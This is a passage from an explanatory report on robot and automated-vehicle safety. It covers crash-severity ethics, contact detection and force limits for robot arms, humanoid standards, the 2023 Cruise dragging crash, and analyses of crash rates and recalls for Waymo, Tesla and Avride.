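The ban on personal features limits the accuracy of a severity model. In Monfort and Mueller's formula, an average 30-year-old hit at 40 km/h has a 25 per cent risk of serious injury, and an 80-year-old has a 59 per cent risk. A planner that used these figures would steer towards the younger person. Similarly, a planner that took helmets into account would steer towards a cyclist wearing one, penalising the cyclist who had taken more care. Geisslinger and colleagues leave age and gender out of their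 model for ethical reasons. This makes its predictions less accurate, but the loss is worth accepting, particularly since age estimates from cameras are often poor.

### Why crash dilemmas can mislead

Many thought experiments about automated cars describe a choice between certain deaths. In one that Davnall quotes, a car must hit and kill either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman. Davnall objects that outcomes are never so certain on real roads. A small change in speed or angle can decide whether somebody lives, people may jump out of the way, and a street-level camera may not show how many people are standing behind those in front. Software that looked up personal details to choose whom to hit would need constant access to private data about everyone nearby.

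The thought experiments also tend to leave out braking and begin after the important decisions. In the swerving example, what happened in the half second before the emergency mattered more than any ranking of the two people. Survey answers about cases where someone is certain to die are therefore a poor guide to how a car should drive.

An ethical question remains even when a collision is very unlikely. A car driving between a truck and a cyclist has to choose how much room to leave on each side. Moving a little to one side shifts a small risk from one person to another, and a fleet repeats that choice millions of times. Geisslinger found that planners based on different ethical principles often produced paths that were hard to tell apart in a single scenario, but their total harm differed substantially over 2,000 scenarios.

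Researchers haven't settled how to make these choices. *A comprehensive review of machine learning approaches for decision-making in autonomous vehicles* (Maidin, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) still lists ethical uncertainty in unavoidable collisions among the field's open problems. Without waiting for a solution, regulators could measure how much room a company's vehicles leave for cyclists and how early they slow down near pedestrians in ordinary traffic.

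## Detecting contact and responding to it

Slowing down reduces the harm of an impact, but the machine can cause more harm by what it does next. A robot arm that keeps pushing may crush the hand it has just bumped, and a car that drives on may drag the person it has hit. The machine has to detect the contact, work out which part of its body touched what, and then choose a response.

### Estimating force from the motors

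Many robot arms have no touch-sensitive skin, so they detect contact through their motors. The controller uses a model of the arm to predict the torque (turning force) each joint needs for the planned movement, then compares this with the actual torque, which it estimates from the motor current. An unexplained difference suggests that something is pushing on the arm.

Suppose an arm is stretched out straight, with its elbow 0.4 m from its shoulder. The shoulder motor supplies 12 newton-metres (Nm) more than the model predicts, and the elbow motor 4 Nm more. A force F acting x metres beyond the elbow adds F × (0.4 + x) at the shoulder and F × x at the elbow. Subtracting the elbow value from the shoulder value gives F × 0.4 = 8, so the force is 20 N and it acts 0.2 m beyond the elbow. The controller couldn't distinguish this from a 60 N push on the upper arm using the shoulder reading alone.

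The prediction also depends on the arm's acceleration, which is hard to calculate from position readings without amplifying their noise. Many controllers track momentum instead. For one joint that starts at rest, the estimated external torque is

r = K × (Iω − ∫(τ_m − τ_g + r) dt)

Here I is the joint's inertia, ω is its turning speed, τ_m is the motor torque and τ_g is the torque needed to overcome gravity and friction. The estimate r approaches the true external torque with a delay of about 1/K seconds. With K = 50 per second, it reaches 63 per cent of the true value after 20 milliseconds. A larger K makes the estimate faster but noisier.

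The designer must then decide how much unexplained torque counts as contact. If the arm picks up a 2 kg part that the model doesn't include, 0.6 m from the shoulder, the shoulder torque rises by about 12 Nm, as much as in the 20 N push. A low threshold therefore causes needless stops. A threshold of 6 Nm at the shoulder would catch a 10 N push at 0.6 m, but a push 0.1 m from the joint would have to exceed 60 N to be detected. Model errors also tend to grow when the arm moves fast, so designers may have to raise the threshold at the speeds where an impact would do the most harm.

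### Stopping, retreating or yielding

The simplest response to contact is to stop. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the first force-limiting methods stopped the robot as soon as the motor currents indicated contact. This works well after a bump in open space, but if the arm has pinned someone's hand against a table, locking the joints keeps the hand trapped.

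Backing the arm up along the path it just followed would release a trapped hand, although someone may have stepped into that path. The arm can also go limp, with its motors supporting only its own weight, so that the person can push it away. But if the arm is holding something heavy that the controller's model doesn't include, it would sink. The controller can use the change in force over time to help it choose a response. A brief spike suggests a bump, while a force that persists after the arm has stopped suggests that someone is trapped.

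Safety around early industrial robots relied on keeping people out. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) describes how an automated transfer vehicle killed Robert Williams at a Ford factory in Michigan in 1979. It crushed him from behind while he was fetching parts from a storage rack, and half an hour passed before anyone found him. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a safety fence and accidentally activated the robot arm he was trying to repair. Opening the fence would have cut the power, but his colleagues didn't know this and couldn't help him. In the US in 1984, the back end of a robot crushed an operator who had apparently thought that side was safe.

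### Force and pressure limits

A robot that shares a space with people needs a limit on how hard it may touch them. The specification ISO/TS 15066, which also covers keeping a safe distance from workers, sets this limit at the onset of pain. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that the specification treats any unintended contact as a hazard and does not permit even slight injury.

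*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces the specification's force and pressure limits to a pain study and to earlier German recommendations on forces that carry a low risk of minor injury. In the study, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. For the chest, the specification allows a sustained force of 140 N, roughly the weight of a 14 kg object, and a pressure of 120 N per square centimetre on the breastbone. The force limit is also 140 N for the hand, but only 65 N for the face. The limits double for contacts shorter than half a second on most of the body, but not on the head.

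To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents soft tissue. At the moment of greatest compression, both masses move at the same speed, and the energy stored in the spring is

½ × μ × v², where μ = m_R × m_H/(m_R + m_H)

Here v is the speed at contact, m_R is the part of the robot's mass that takes part in the impact, and m_H is the same for the person. A spring of stiffness k that exerts a force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives

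F = v × √(μ × k)

The specification models the chest as a 40 kg mass with a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kg, the reduced mass μ is 8 kg and a contact at 1 m/s produces 447 N. The limit for brief contact is 280 N, so the robot may move at no more than 0.63 m/s. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, using 0.6 kg and 75 N per millimetre for the hand.

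| Body part | Robot mass 2.5 kg | Robot mass 10 kg | Robot mass 40 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 1.15 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| Hand, free to move | 1.47 m/s | 1.36 m/s | 1.33 m/s |
| Hand against a table | 0.65 m/s | 0.32 m/s | 0.16 m/s |

The robot's mass hardly matters when the robot hits a free hand, because the hand is light and moves away. A hand resting on a table can't move, so it absorbs all the robot's energy. The robot's shape also affects how fast it may move. A corner with an area of half a square centimetre would reach the breastbone's pressure limit for brief contact at 120 N, which cuts the permitted speed for the 10 kg robot from 0.63 to 0.27 m/s.

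In the chest example, the force peaks about 28 milliseconds after first contact. A controller with the 20-millisecond delay described above could do little to reduce that peak, so the robot must already be moving slowly enough when it touches someone. Detection matters more after the peak, when the robot has half a second to bring the force below the sustained limit.

### How far to trust the limits

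The limits are based on little evidence. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that subjects began to feel pain below the specification's limits and reached the most pain they could bear above them. Very few of those who reached that maximum had even minor bruising. This suggests that contact within the limits may hurt but is unlikely to injure a healthy adult. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* supports doubling the limits for impacts, but notes that most studies have tested only clamping. Children and frail people may need lower limits.

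The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 keeps these limits unchanged. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it makes force limiting a binding requirement but puts the pain tables in an annex that is only guidance. Zanella and colleagues point out that the new edition also no longer calls robots themselves collaborative. It uses the term only for applications, since even a gentle arm becomes dangerous when fitted with a knife.

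*A General Safety Framework* also describes two shortcuts from the standard's final draft. A designer may take half the robot's total mass as its effective mass, and contact counts as safe whenever the robot moves below 0.25 m/s. The speed rule doesn't always agree with the spring model. With the specification's values for the face, the model predicts that a 10 kg effective mass moving at 0.25 m/s produces about 120 N, nearly twice the limit.

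### When cutting the power causes a fall

An industrial arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely by braking its joints and cutting the power, but a two-legged robot falls over if it loses power. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a Wall Street Journal report, notes that some humanoids now approach 200 pounds (91 kg). If an 80 kg robot falls and its centre of mass drops 0.8 m, it releases about 630 joules, compared with the roughly 2 joules carried by the 10 kg arm in the earlier example at its permitted speed.

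Designers have proposed several ways to keep a humanoid from toppling after a fault. Neura Robotics says its 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting the battery and electronics in a wheeled base. A legged robot could also keep balancing under power while its arms go limp, but its legs and balance software would then have to keep working after a fault elsewhere. Even a controlled collapse could injure someone trapped beneath the robot.

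Existing standards don't settle how a robot should respond to contact. An IEEE study group (2025) found that most of them assume the robot is fixed in place or stays upright without power. An ISO working group is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. Its published scope includes two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots, but excludes those used in homes and public places. Part 2 will cover how to install the industrial robots for particular jobs.

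The project began formally in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). It had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026, and the group hopes to publish in about May 2028. ISO is also revising ISO 13482, a separate standard for service robots, and lists physical contact with people among the standard's subjects.

Governments are still deciding what to require for humanoid robots. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to set at least 100 standards by 2028, including some on safety. In November 2026 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health asked the public which humanoid hazards deserve most attention and which tests would show that the robots are safe in realistic work. Replies are due by 22 February 2027, according to Occupational Health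 & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026). *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that research on standards lagged behind the technology.

Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no serious injury or death, although a robot had kicked a small child during a performance in China. But few humanoids work close to people yet, so this record is weak evidence of how safe they would be there. At one car-parts factory, for example, a company's robots work inside a plexiglass cage.

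### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A car that has hit someone poses the same problem as the arm that has pinned a hand, but the car is far heavier and has a poor view of what is underneath it. On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

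Cruise commissioned two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports together, with much of Exponent's analysis blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the timelines from the two reports.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
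|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | woman enters the crosswalk | about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | she leaves the Cruise car's lane | about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | she stops in the Nissan's lane | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | Cruise software loses continuous track of her | about 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | she lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 m from the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
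| −0.25 | software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | car hits her; software records a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | left front wheel runs over her | braking |
| 1.78 | car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | car starts to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | left front wheel spins as her body resists the movement | moving |
| 5.8 | mismatched wheel speeds trigger a stop | slowing |
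| 8.8 | car comes to rest about 20 feet (6 m) further on | 0 |

The car stood still for about 0.05 s before it moved again. Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report say that Cruise had programmed the car to travel up to 100 feet (30 m) to find a stopping place. It stopped sooner because the software interpreted the spinning wheel as a failed speed sensor. The woman survived with serious injuries.

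### What Exponent found

Exponent found no broken sensor, computer or brake. The software classified and tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her. It predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either of them would cross the autonomous vehicle's path, not whether they might hit each other.

After that first collision, the software identified her only intermittently. The car eventually braked because it detected that the space ahead was occupied, without identifying the object there. Braking was the right response to an unidentified object, but it began only a quarter of a second before impact and slowed the car by just 0.5 mph.

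Exponent traced the dragging to an error in locating the pedestrian. Just before impact, the car's own body hid most of her from the lidar sensors, leaving only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, in view. The collision software used the latest tracking data and placed her at the side of the car. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

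Better classification alone would not have prevented this. After a collision, Cruise's software treated everything except motor vehicles and similarly large objects as a pedestrian, so it already assumed it might have hit a person. A map error also contributed. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop.

Exponent concluded that the first impact "may not have been avoidable", even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver would probably also have hit the pedestrian. At night, drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard, and at these speeds they need more than a second longer to stop.

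### What Koopman adds

Koopman accepts much of this account but disputes that the car did as well as anyone could expect. He points out that it accelerated throughout the 2.6 seconds when the woman was crossing its lane, gaining about 8 mph, because the software predicted that she would be clear in time. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and reduce speed. He also criticises the software for effectively losing track of the woman, whom another car had just hit a few feet away.

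The published figures support Koopman's argument that earlier braking could have prevented the impact. Exponent calculated that the last chance to avoid the pedestrian came 0.78 s before contact, when she landed in the lane. By then, the software would have had to brake instantly. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 s before she landed, when the Cruise car was about 23 m from the eventual point of impact. Even if the car had taken a full second to respond and then braked at 7 m/s², it would have needed only about 12 m to stop. The redacted parts of Exponent's report may contain a reason for its more cautious conclusion.

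More broadly, he complains that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent compares the car with a slow human when discussing the first impact, yet the industry promotes automated vehicles partly for their fast reactions. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, also urges caution about the report, noting its heavy redactions and Exponent's reputation for working with defendants.

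Exponent writes that an alert human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have made the second movement without investigating first. Koopman goes further and argues that the car should not have moved again without a remote operator's approval. Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

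### The recall and its limits

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company's first meetings with federal and state regulators, the day after the crash. In those meetings, Cruise played or tried to play a video but didn't mention the dragging. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the full recording. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

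On 7 November Cruise filed recall 23E-086, which covered 950 vehicles. The defective collision software could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Cruise sent a software update to its supervised test vehicles and promised to repair the driverless ones before they returned to service, according to *Cruise Llc*, a copy of the recall record. The company told NHTSA that a car with the update would have stayed still in the October crash.

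That fixes the most harmful error, but the recall doesn't cover the car's acceleration towards the crosswalk or its failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the investigation in January, partly because Cruise had ceased operating. The agency had reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision. Because the fleet no longer operates, nobody can check how the updated software would have handled another person under a car.

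### When to stay still

Cruise designed the pullover to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Koopman notes that, despite its name, this state doesn't have to carry the least risk. A stopped car may block traffic or an ambulance, and another vehicle may hit it. He suggests that public anger over stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly.

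The choice between moving and staying still depends on two probabilities. Let q be the chance that somebody is trapped under or against the car, and s the chance that waiting leads to an equally severe injury, such as when another vehicle hits the stopped car. Moving is safer only if q is less than s. On a 25 mph city street, s might be 1 in 100,000 for a one-minute wait. After the car hits a probable pedestrian and loses track of them, q could easily be 1 in 10. With these invented figures, q is 10,000 times s, so the car should stay still even if that ratio is a thousand times too high.

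On a fast road in fog, s might rise to 1 in 100. If the car has only scraped another vehicle and cameras show that nobody has got out, q could be far lower than s, so the car should move off the road. Always pulling over or always staying put will therefore be wrong in some cases.

After an impact, a car should stay still until its software has confirmed that moving is safe, because its sensors are least reliable directly around and beneath it. Koopman argues that, at a minimum, the software should be able to locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under the car. It would have to find each person it was tracking before the impact and confirm that they are clear of the car. Anyone it can no longer find should be treated as possibly trapped. This rule would have kept the Cruise car still even though the software misclassified the impact, since it had been tracking a pedestrian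 seconds earlier and could no longer locate her.

A remote operator can supply some of the missing evidence if the car waits and shows them the right view. The woman's feet and lower legs stayed visible in the left side camera throughout the dragging. But an operator's approval alone isn't sufficient. Cruise's response team first labelled the crash minor, based on remote assistance's report. Cameras or other sensors covering the space under the car would give both the software and the operator better evidence.

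If the car does move, it should creep and stop at the first sign of resistance. In San Francisco, the wheel began to spin about two seconds after the car pulled away, but the car took another five seconds to stop. Staying still can also prolong an injury when a wheel is on someone, but rescuers at the scene can judge better than the software whether to lift the car or roll it. The emergency crew asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car where it was while they freed the woman.

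## How well collision avoidance works in use

Measuring how often a collision avoidance system succeeds requires crash counts from many vehicles and an estimate of how many crashes they would have had without the system. The Cruise crash exposed several faults, but a success rate can't be calculated from a single crash.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking has the longest record, because carmakers have sold millions of otherwise similar cars with and without it. PARTS, a partnership between US carmakers and NHTSA, reported in January 2025 that the system prevented about half of the crashes in which an equipped car would have hit the vehicle ahead. The reduction grew from 46 per cent for model years 2015–2017 to 52 per cent for 2021–2023.

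The results for pedestrians are weaker. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found in 2022 that cars with pedestrian braking hit pedestrians 27 per cent less often than cars without it. The reduction was about a third in daylight and on lit roads, but she found no benefit on unlit roads at night. The PARTS study found a reduction of only about 9 per cent in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles. Both studies mostly cover cars older than those that did better in the American Automobile Association's recent night tests, so the reductions may be larger for new cars.

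NHTSA wrote its braking standard, FMVSS 127, partly to improve automatic braking in the dark. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that a car must avoid a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians by day and night. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, but the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA completes the change. Preliminary tests of 2025 models found that they did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light, according to Jacob's *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*.

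Carmakers sued over the rule in early 2025. A Reuters report carried by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, quotes their trade group as calling the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology. The group also argues that the rule would make cars behave erratically. This objection reflects the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. A car at 62 mph needs about 69 m to stop on a dry road, so its software must start an emergency stop while it still has little evidence of an obstacle.

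NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. If that is right, and carmakers improve nothing without the rule, a two-year delay would result in about 720 more deaths. Twenty carmakers had already fitted automatic brakes to at least 95 per cent of their new vehicles by the end of 2023, so nearly all the benefit would come from better automatic brakes.

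### Waymo's crash rates

Researchers cannot directly compare a driverless car with the same model driven by a person, so they compare whole driverless fleets with human drivers. The largest public record comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of June 2026.

Waymo mainly counts three types of crash, regardless of fault: those that injure anyone, those that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and those in which police record a death or an incapacitating injury. The human benchmark comes from police records of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the benchmark for injuries, assuming that people don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes to police.

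| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury: vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury: pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury: cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
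| Injury: front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The counts in the first three rows were calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The ranges include only chance variation in Waymo's count, not uncertainty in the human benchmark, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Front-to-rear crashes account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and show the smallest improvement. A robotaxi can do little to prevent being hit from behind, apart from avoiding needless hard braking. Waymo's table doesn't separate crashes in which its car was hit from those in which it hit another vehicle.

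### Is the comparison fair?

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction is still 74 per cent.

Robotaxis often drive empty, and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that this can lower the injury rate without any improvement in driving, because fewer people are exposed to injury. But airbag deployments depend less on how many people are aboard, and they fell by the same 82 per cent.

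Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing new, sensor-laden cars with an average fleet, including old cars and distracted drivers, mainly shows the value of automatic brakes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an insurance study at 25.3 million miles that addresses the objection about old cars. In that study, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern driver assistance.

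A fairer complaint is that the human average includes distracted and drunk drivers. If careful, sober drivers had half the average injury rate, Waymo's rate would still be much lower than theirs, by about 64 per cent, compared with 82 per cent below the average.

The most useful independent check is an IIHS study. It used Waymo's mileage, but IIHS researchers read the description of each reported crash and decided whether an ordinary driver would have told the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that only 22 per cent of 736 incidents from all companies met that test. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

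Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower, with a range of roughly 60 to 76 per cent from chance alone. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count adds more uncertainty, but even if they had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, the rate would still have been 37 per cent lower. For injury crashes, they found a reduction of 81 per cent, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

The results varied much more between cities. IIHS found a rate 76 per cent below the human one in Phoenix, 35 per cent below it in San Francisco, and 4 per cent above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, and only Waymo's figure is adjusted for neighbourhood. That adjustment is reasonable, since downtown streets are more dangerous than quiet suburbs, but the San Francisco result probably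 depends on it more than the others do.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. It argues that police databases don't count untouched vehicles either, so including these crashes would make the comparison unfair. That is a good reason to exclude them here, but someone should still count them, because a robotaxi that stops suddenly could cause two other cars to collide.

The estimates have changed little as mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study at 7.1 million miles that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to the 82 per cent at 271 million. Together with the IIHS result, this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than average drivers do. Both comparisons exclude freeways, where IIHS notes that 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, so they don't show whether Waymo's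 cars are safer there.

### Why deaths need so many miles

Fatal crashes are so rare that even Waymo's mileage can barely measure them. If deaths happen at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is

e^(−rm)

A fleet must drive about 3/r miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is below r per mile. If the rate were r, the chance of no deaths in m miles would be e^(−rm), which falls to 0.05 when rm = ln 20, or about 3.

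About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles of driving in the United States, so a fleet with no deaths would need about 250 million miles to show that its death rate is lower. With one death, it would need about 395 million. *Data*, an Arizona news report, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road, and was killed by another car, whose driver fled. In a comparison that ignores fault, that death counts, and 271 million miles are too few to show a lower death rate.

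A safer fleet can also fail the test through bad luck. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would average 1.5 deaths over 250 million miles and have only a 22 per cent chance of having none. The national death rate is a rough benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads.

Serious injuries are more informative for now, because human drivers would have caused 58 of them over the distance Waymo has driven. But a company changes its software many times while its fleet covers that distance, so the fleet's long record is better evidence that the company develops and checks its software well than that the latest release is safe.

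### What crash reports leave out

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. According to Infobae, NHTSA's order defines a crash as any physical contact with another vehicle, a person or property. Until NHTSA revised the order in 2025, scraping the car's underside on the way into a car park could count as a crash. Infobae counts 797 Waymo crashes in six months, but 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mph.

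The bigger gap is in mileage data, since companies generally don't have to disclose how far their vehicles travel. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). IIHS identified 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes that people would probably have reported to police, but it couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company.

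Tesla's reports show other problems. Tesla began commercial rides in its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals, in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* found four Cybercab crashes in the federal file for automated driving systems, all at 5 mph or less and without injuries. In two of them, another vehicle hit the Cybercab. In the others, it drove into a flooded pothole and over a raised concrete edge, then across a pavement and down a kerb.

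The last crash was harmless because the car was moving at 3 mph and nobody was in the way, but the car crossed a space meant for pedestrians. Across all 43 reports on Tesla's robotaxis, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph. Such low speeds limit injuries, but they also mean the reports provide limited evidence about faster driving.

Four more Cybercabs crashed in September with human test drivers aboard, one at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. Two of the crashes caused minor injuries. Tesla redacted the descriptions of all four as confidential business information, so outsiders can't tell whether the software, the test driver or someone else caused each crash.

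In October Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles. By the rule above, this puts its injury-crash rate below about 0.96 per million miles with 95 per cent confidence, well under Waymo's human benchmark of 3.25 for Austin. The two sets of miles are not comparable, however, because Tesla restricts its service to slow streets and car parks and leaves out miles with a safety monitor aboard. The result also does not establish that Tesla matches Waymo, since a fleet with Waymo's injury rate would have a 12 per cent chance of causing no injuries over the same distance. The absence of serious injuries is weak evidence of safety, because human drivers would be expected to cause only about half of one over that distance.

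After a crash, investigators may not know whether a driver-assistance system was on. In the Fairfield crash of October 2026, the main evidence that Tesla's Full Self-Driving was engaged is still the driver's account. Drivers may want to blame the software, or may misremember what they switched on. Digital Trends notes that the California Highway Patrol has not released the car's model or software version.

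The car's data logs could settle the question. If they confirm his account, investigators will have to explain why the software didn't stop for the closed road and why the cabin camera didn't detect a sleeping driver. Without that confirmation, the crash won't count as evidence about the software.

### Waymo and the school buses

A recall offers a different kind of evidence, because the company describes a fault, installs a remedy and can then check whether the fault returns. Installing an update on every car doesn't show that the update fixed the fault.

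Waymo's robotaxis began passing stopped school buses in September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars slowed or stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing, then drove on too soon. Waymo had designed its software to avoid obstructing "priority vehicles", which include school buses. After a new release changed how the software predicted what others intended to do, it began to classify the waiting robotaxi as obstructing the bus.

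In effect, the software weighed the requirement to stay stopped against the aim of not obstructing anyone. The fix ranks staying stopped above moving out of the way, which brings staying stopped closer to a constraint than a preference. Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

Waymo's robotaxis continued to pass school buses illegally after the company announced software updates to fix the problem. The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after the announcement, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every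 car. Austin's schools documented 19 violations in all, including one in which a robotaxi started moving while a student was crossing.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Eight months without a citation is a good sign, but those months include the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it. Most of the incidents happened after the remedy, but that doesn't prove the rate stayed the same, since the original fault lasted about two months and the period after the fix about a year. Determining whether the update worked would require the number of violations per thousand encounters with a stopped bus, before and after the update. Waymo's recall report doesn't include these rates.

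### Construction zones and lane changes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on Waymo's freeway recall, describes six events in April 2026 in which robotaxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, improved how its operations team handled known closures, and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

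The April measures relied partly on advance notice of closures. In May, the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding another hazard. Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it detects a possible one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the recall report includes no results from after that return.

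Federal crash data would not have revealed this fault in Phoenix. *Data* found no crash there involving a Waymo vehicle and freeway construction, and the school-bus violations caused no collisions either. So a company can have an excellent crash rate and a dangerous fault that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Koopman, whom Infobae also quotes, warns that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down such cases. He is right that the figures can't replace an account of individual faults, but they can still be accurate.

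In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes involving cars from Avride, a smaller company that carries passengers through Uber in Dallas (*Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness*, 2026). One crash reportedly caused a minor injury. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for vehicles ahead and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. A human operator was behind the wheel in every crash.

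Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August. The company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that its software could make inaccurate sideways movements "with high confidence", sometimes too abruptly for the operator to intervene. These confident mistakes are a calibration failure, and a human supervisor is a poor safeguard against them. The remedy limits sideways movement and blocks a lane change when the software detects a possible conflict.

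Avride finished installing those limits on 27 April, before the investigation opened. According to The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, Avride says its incidents per mile have fallen. The recall report contains no mileage, so it can't be used to check that claim. The recall also covers only sideways movements, so it doesn't address the cars that failed to slow for a vehicle ahead or hit stationary objects.

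### Testing before the crash

Fleet records and recalls measure safety only after the public has been exposed to the risk. Scenario tests are meant to find faults earlier by staging difficult situations on a track or in simulation.

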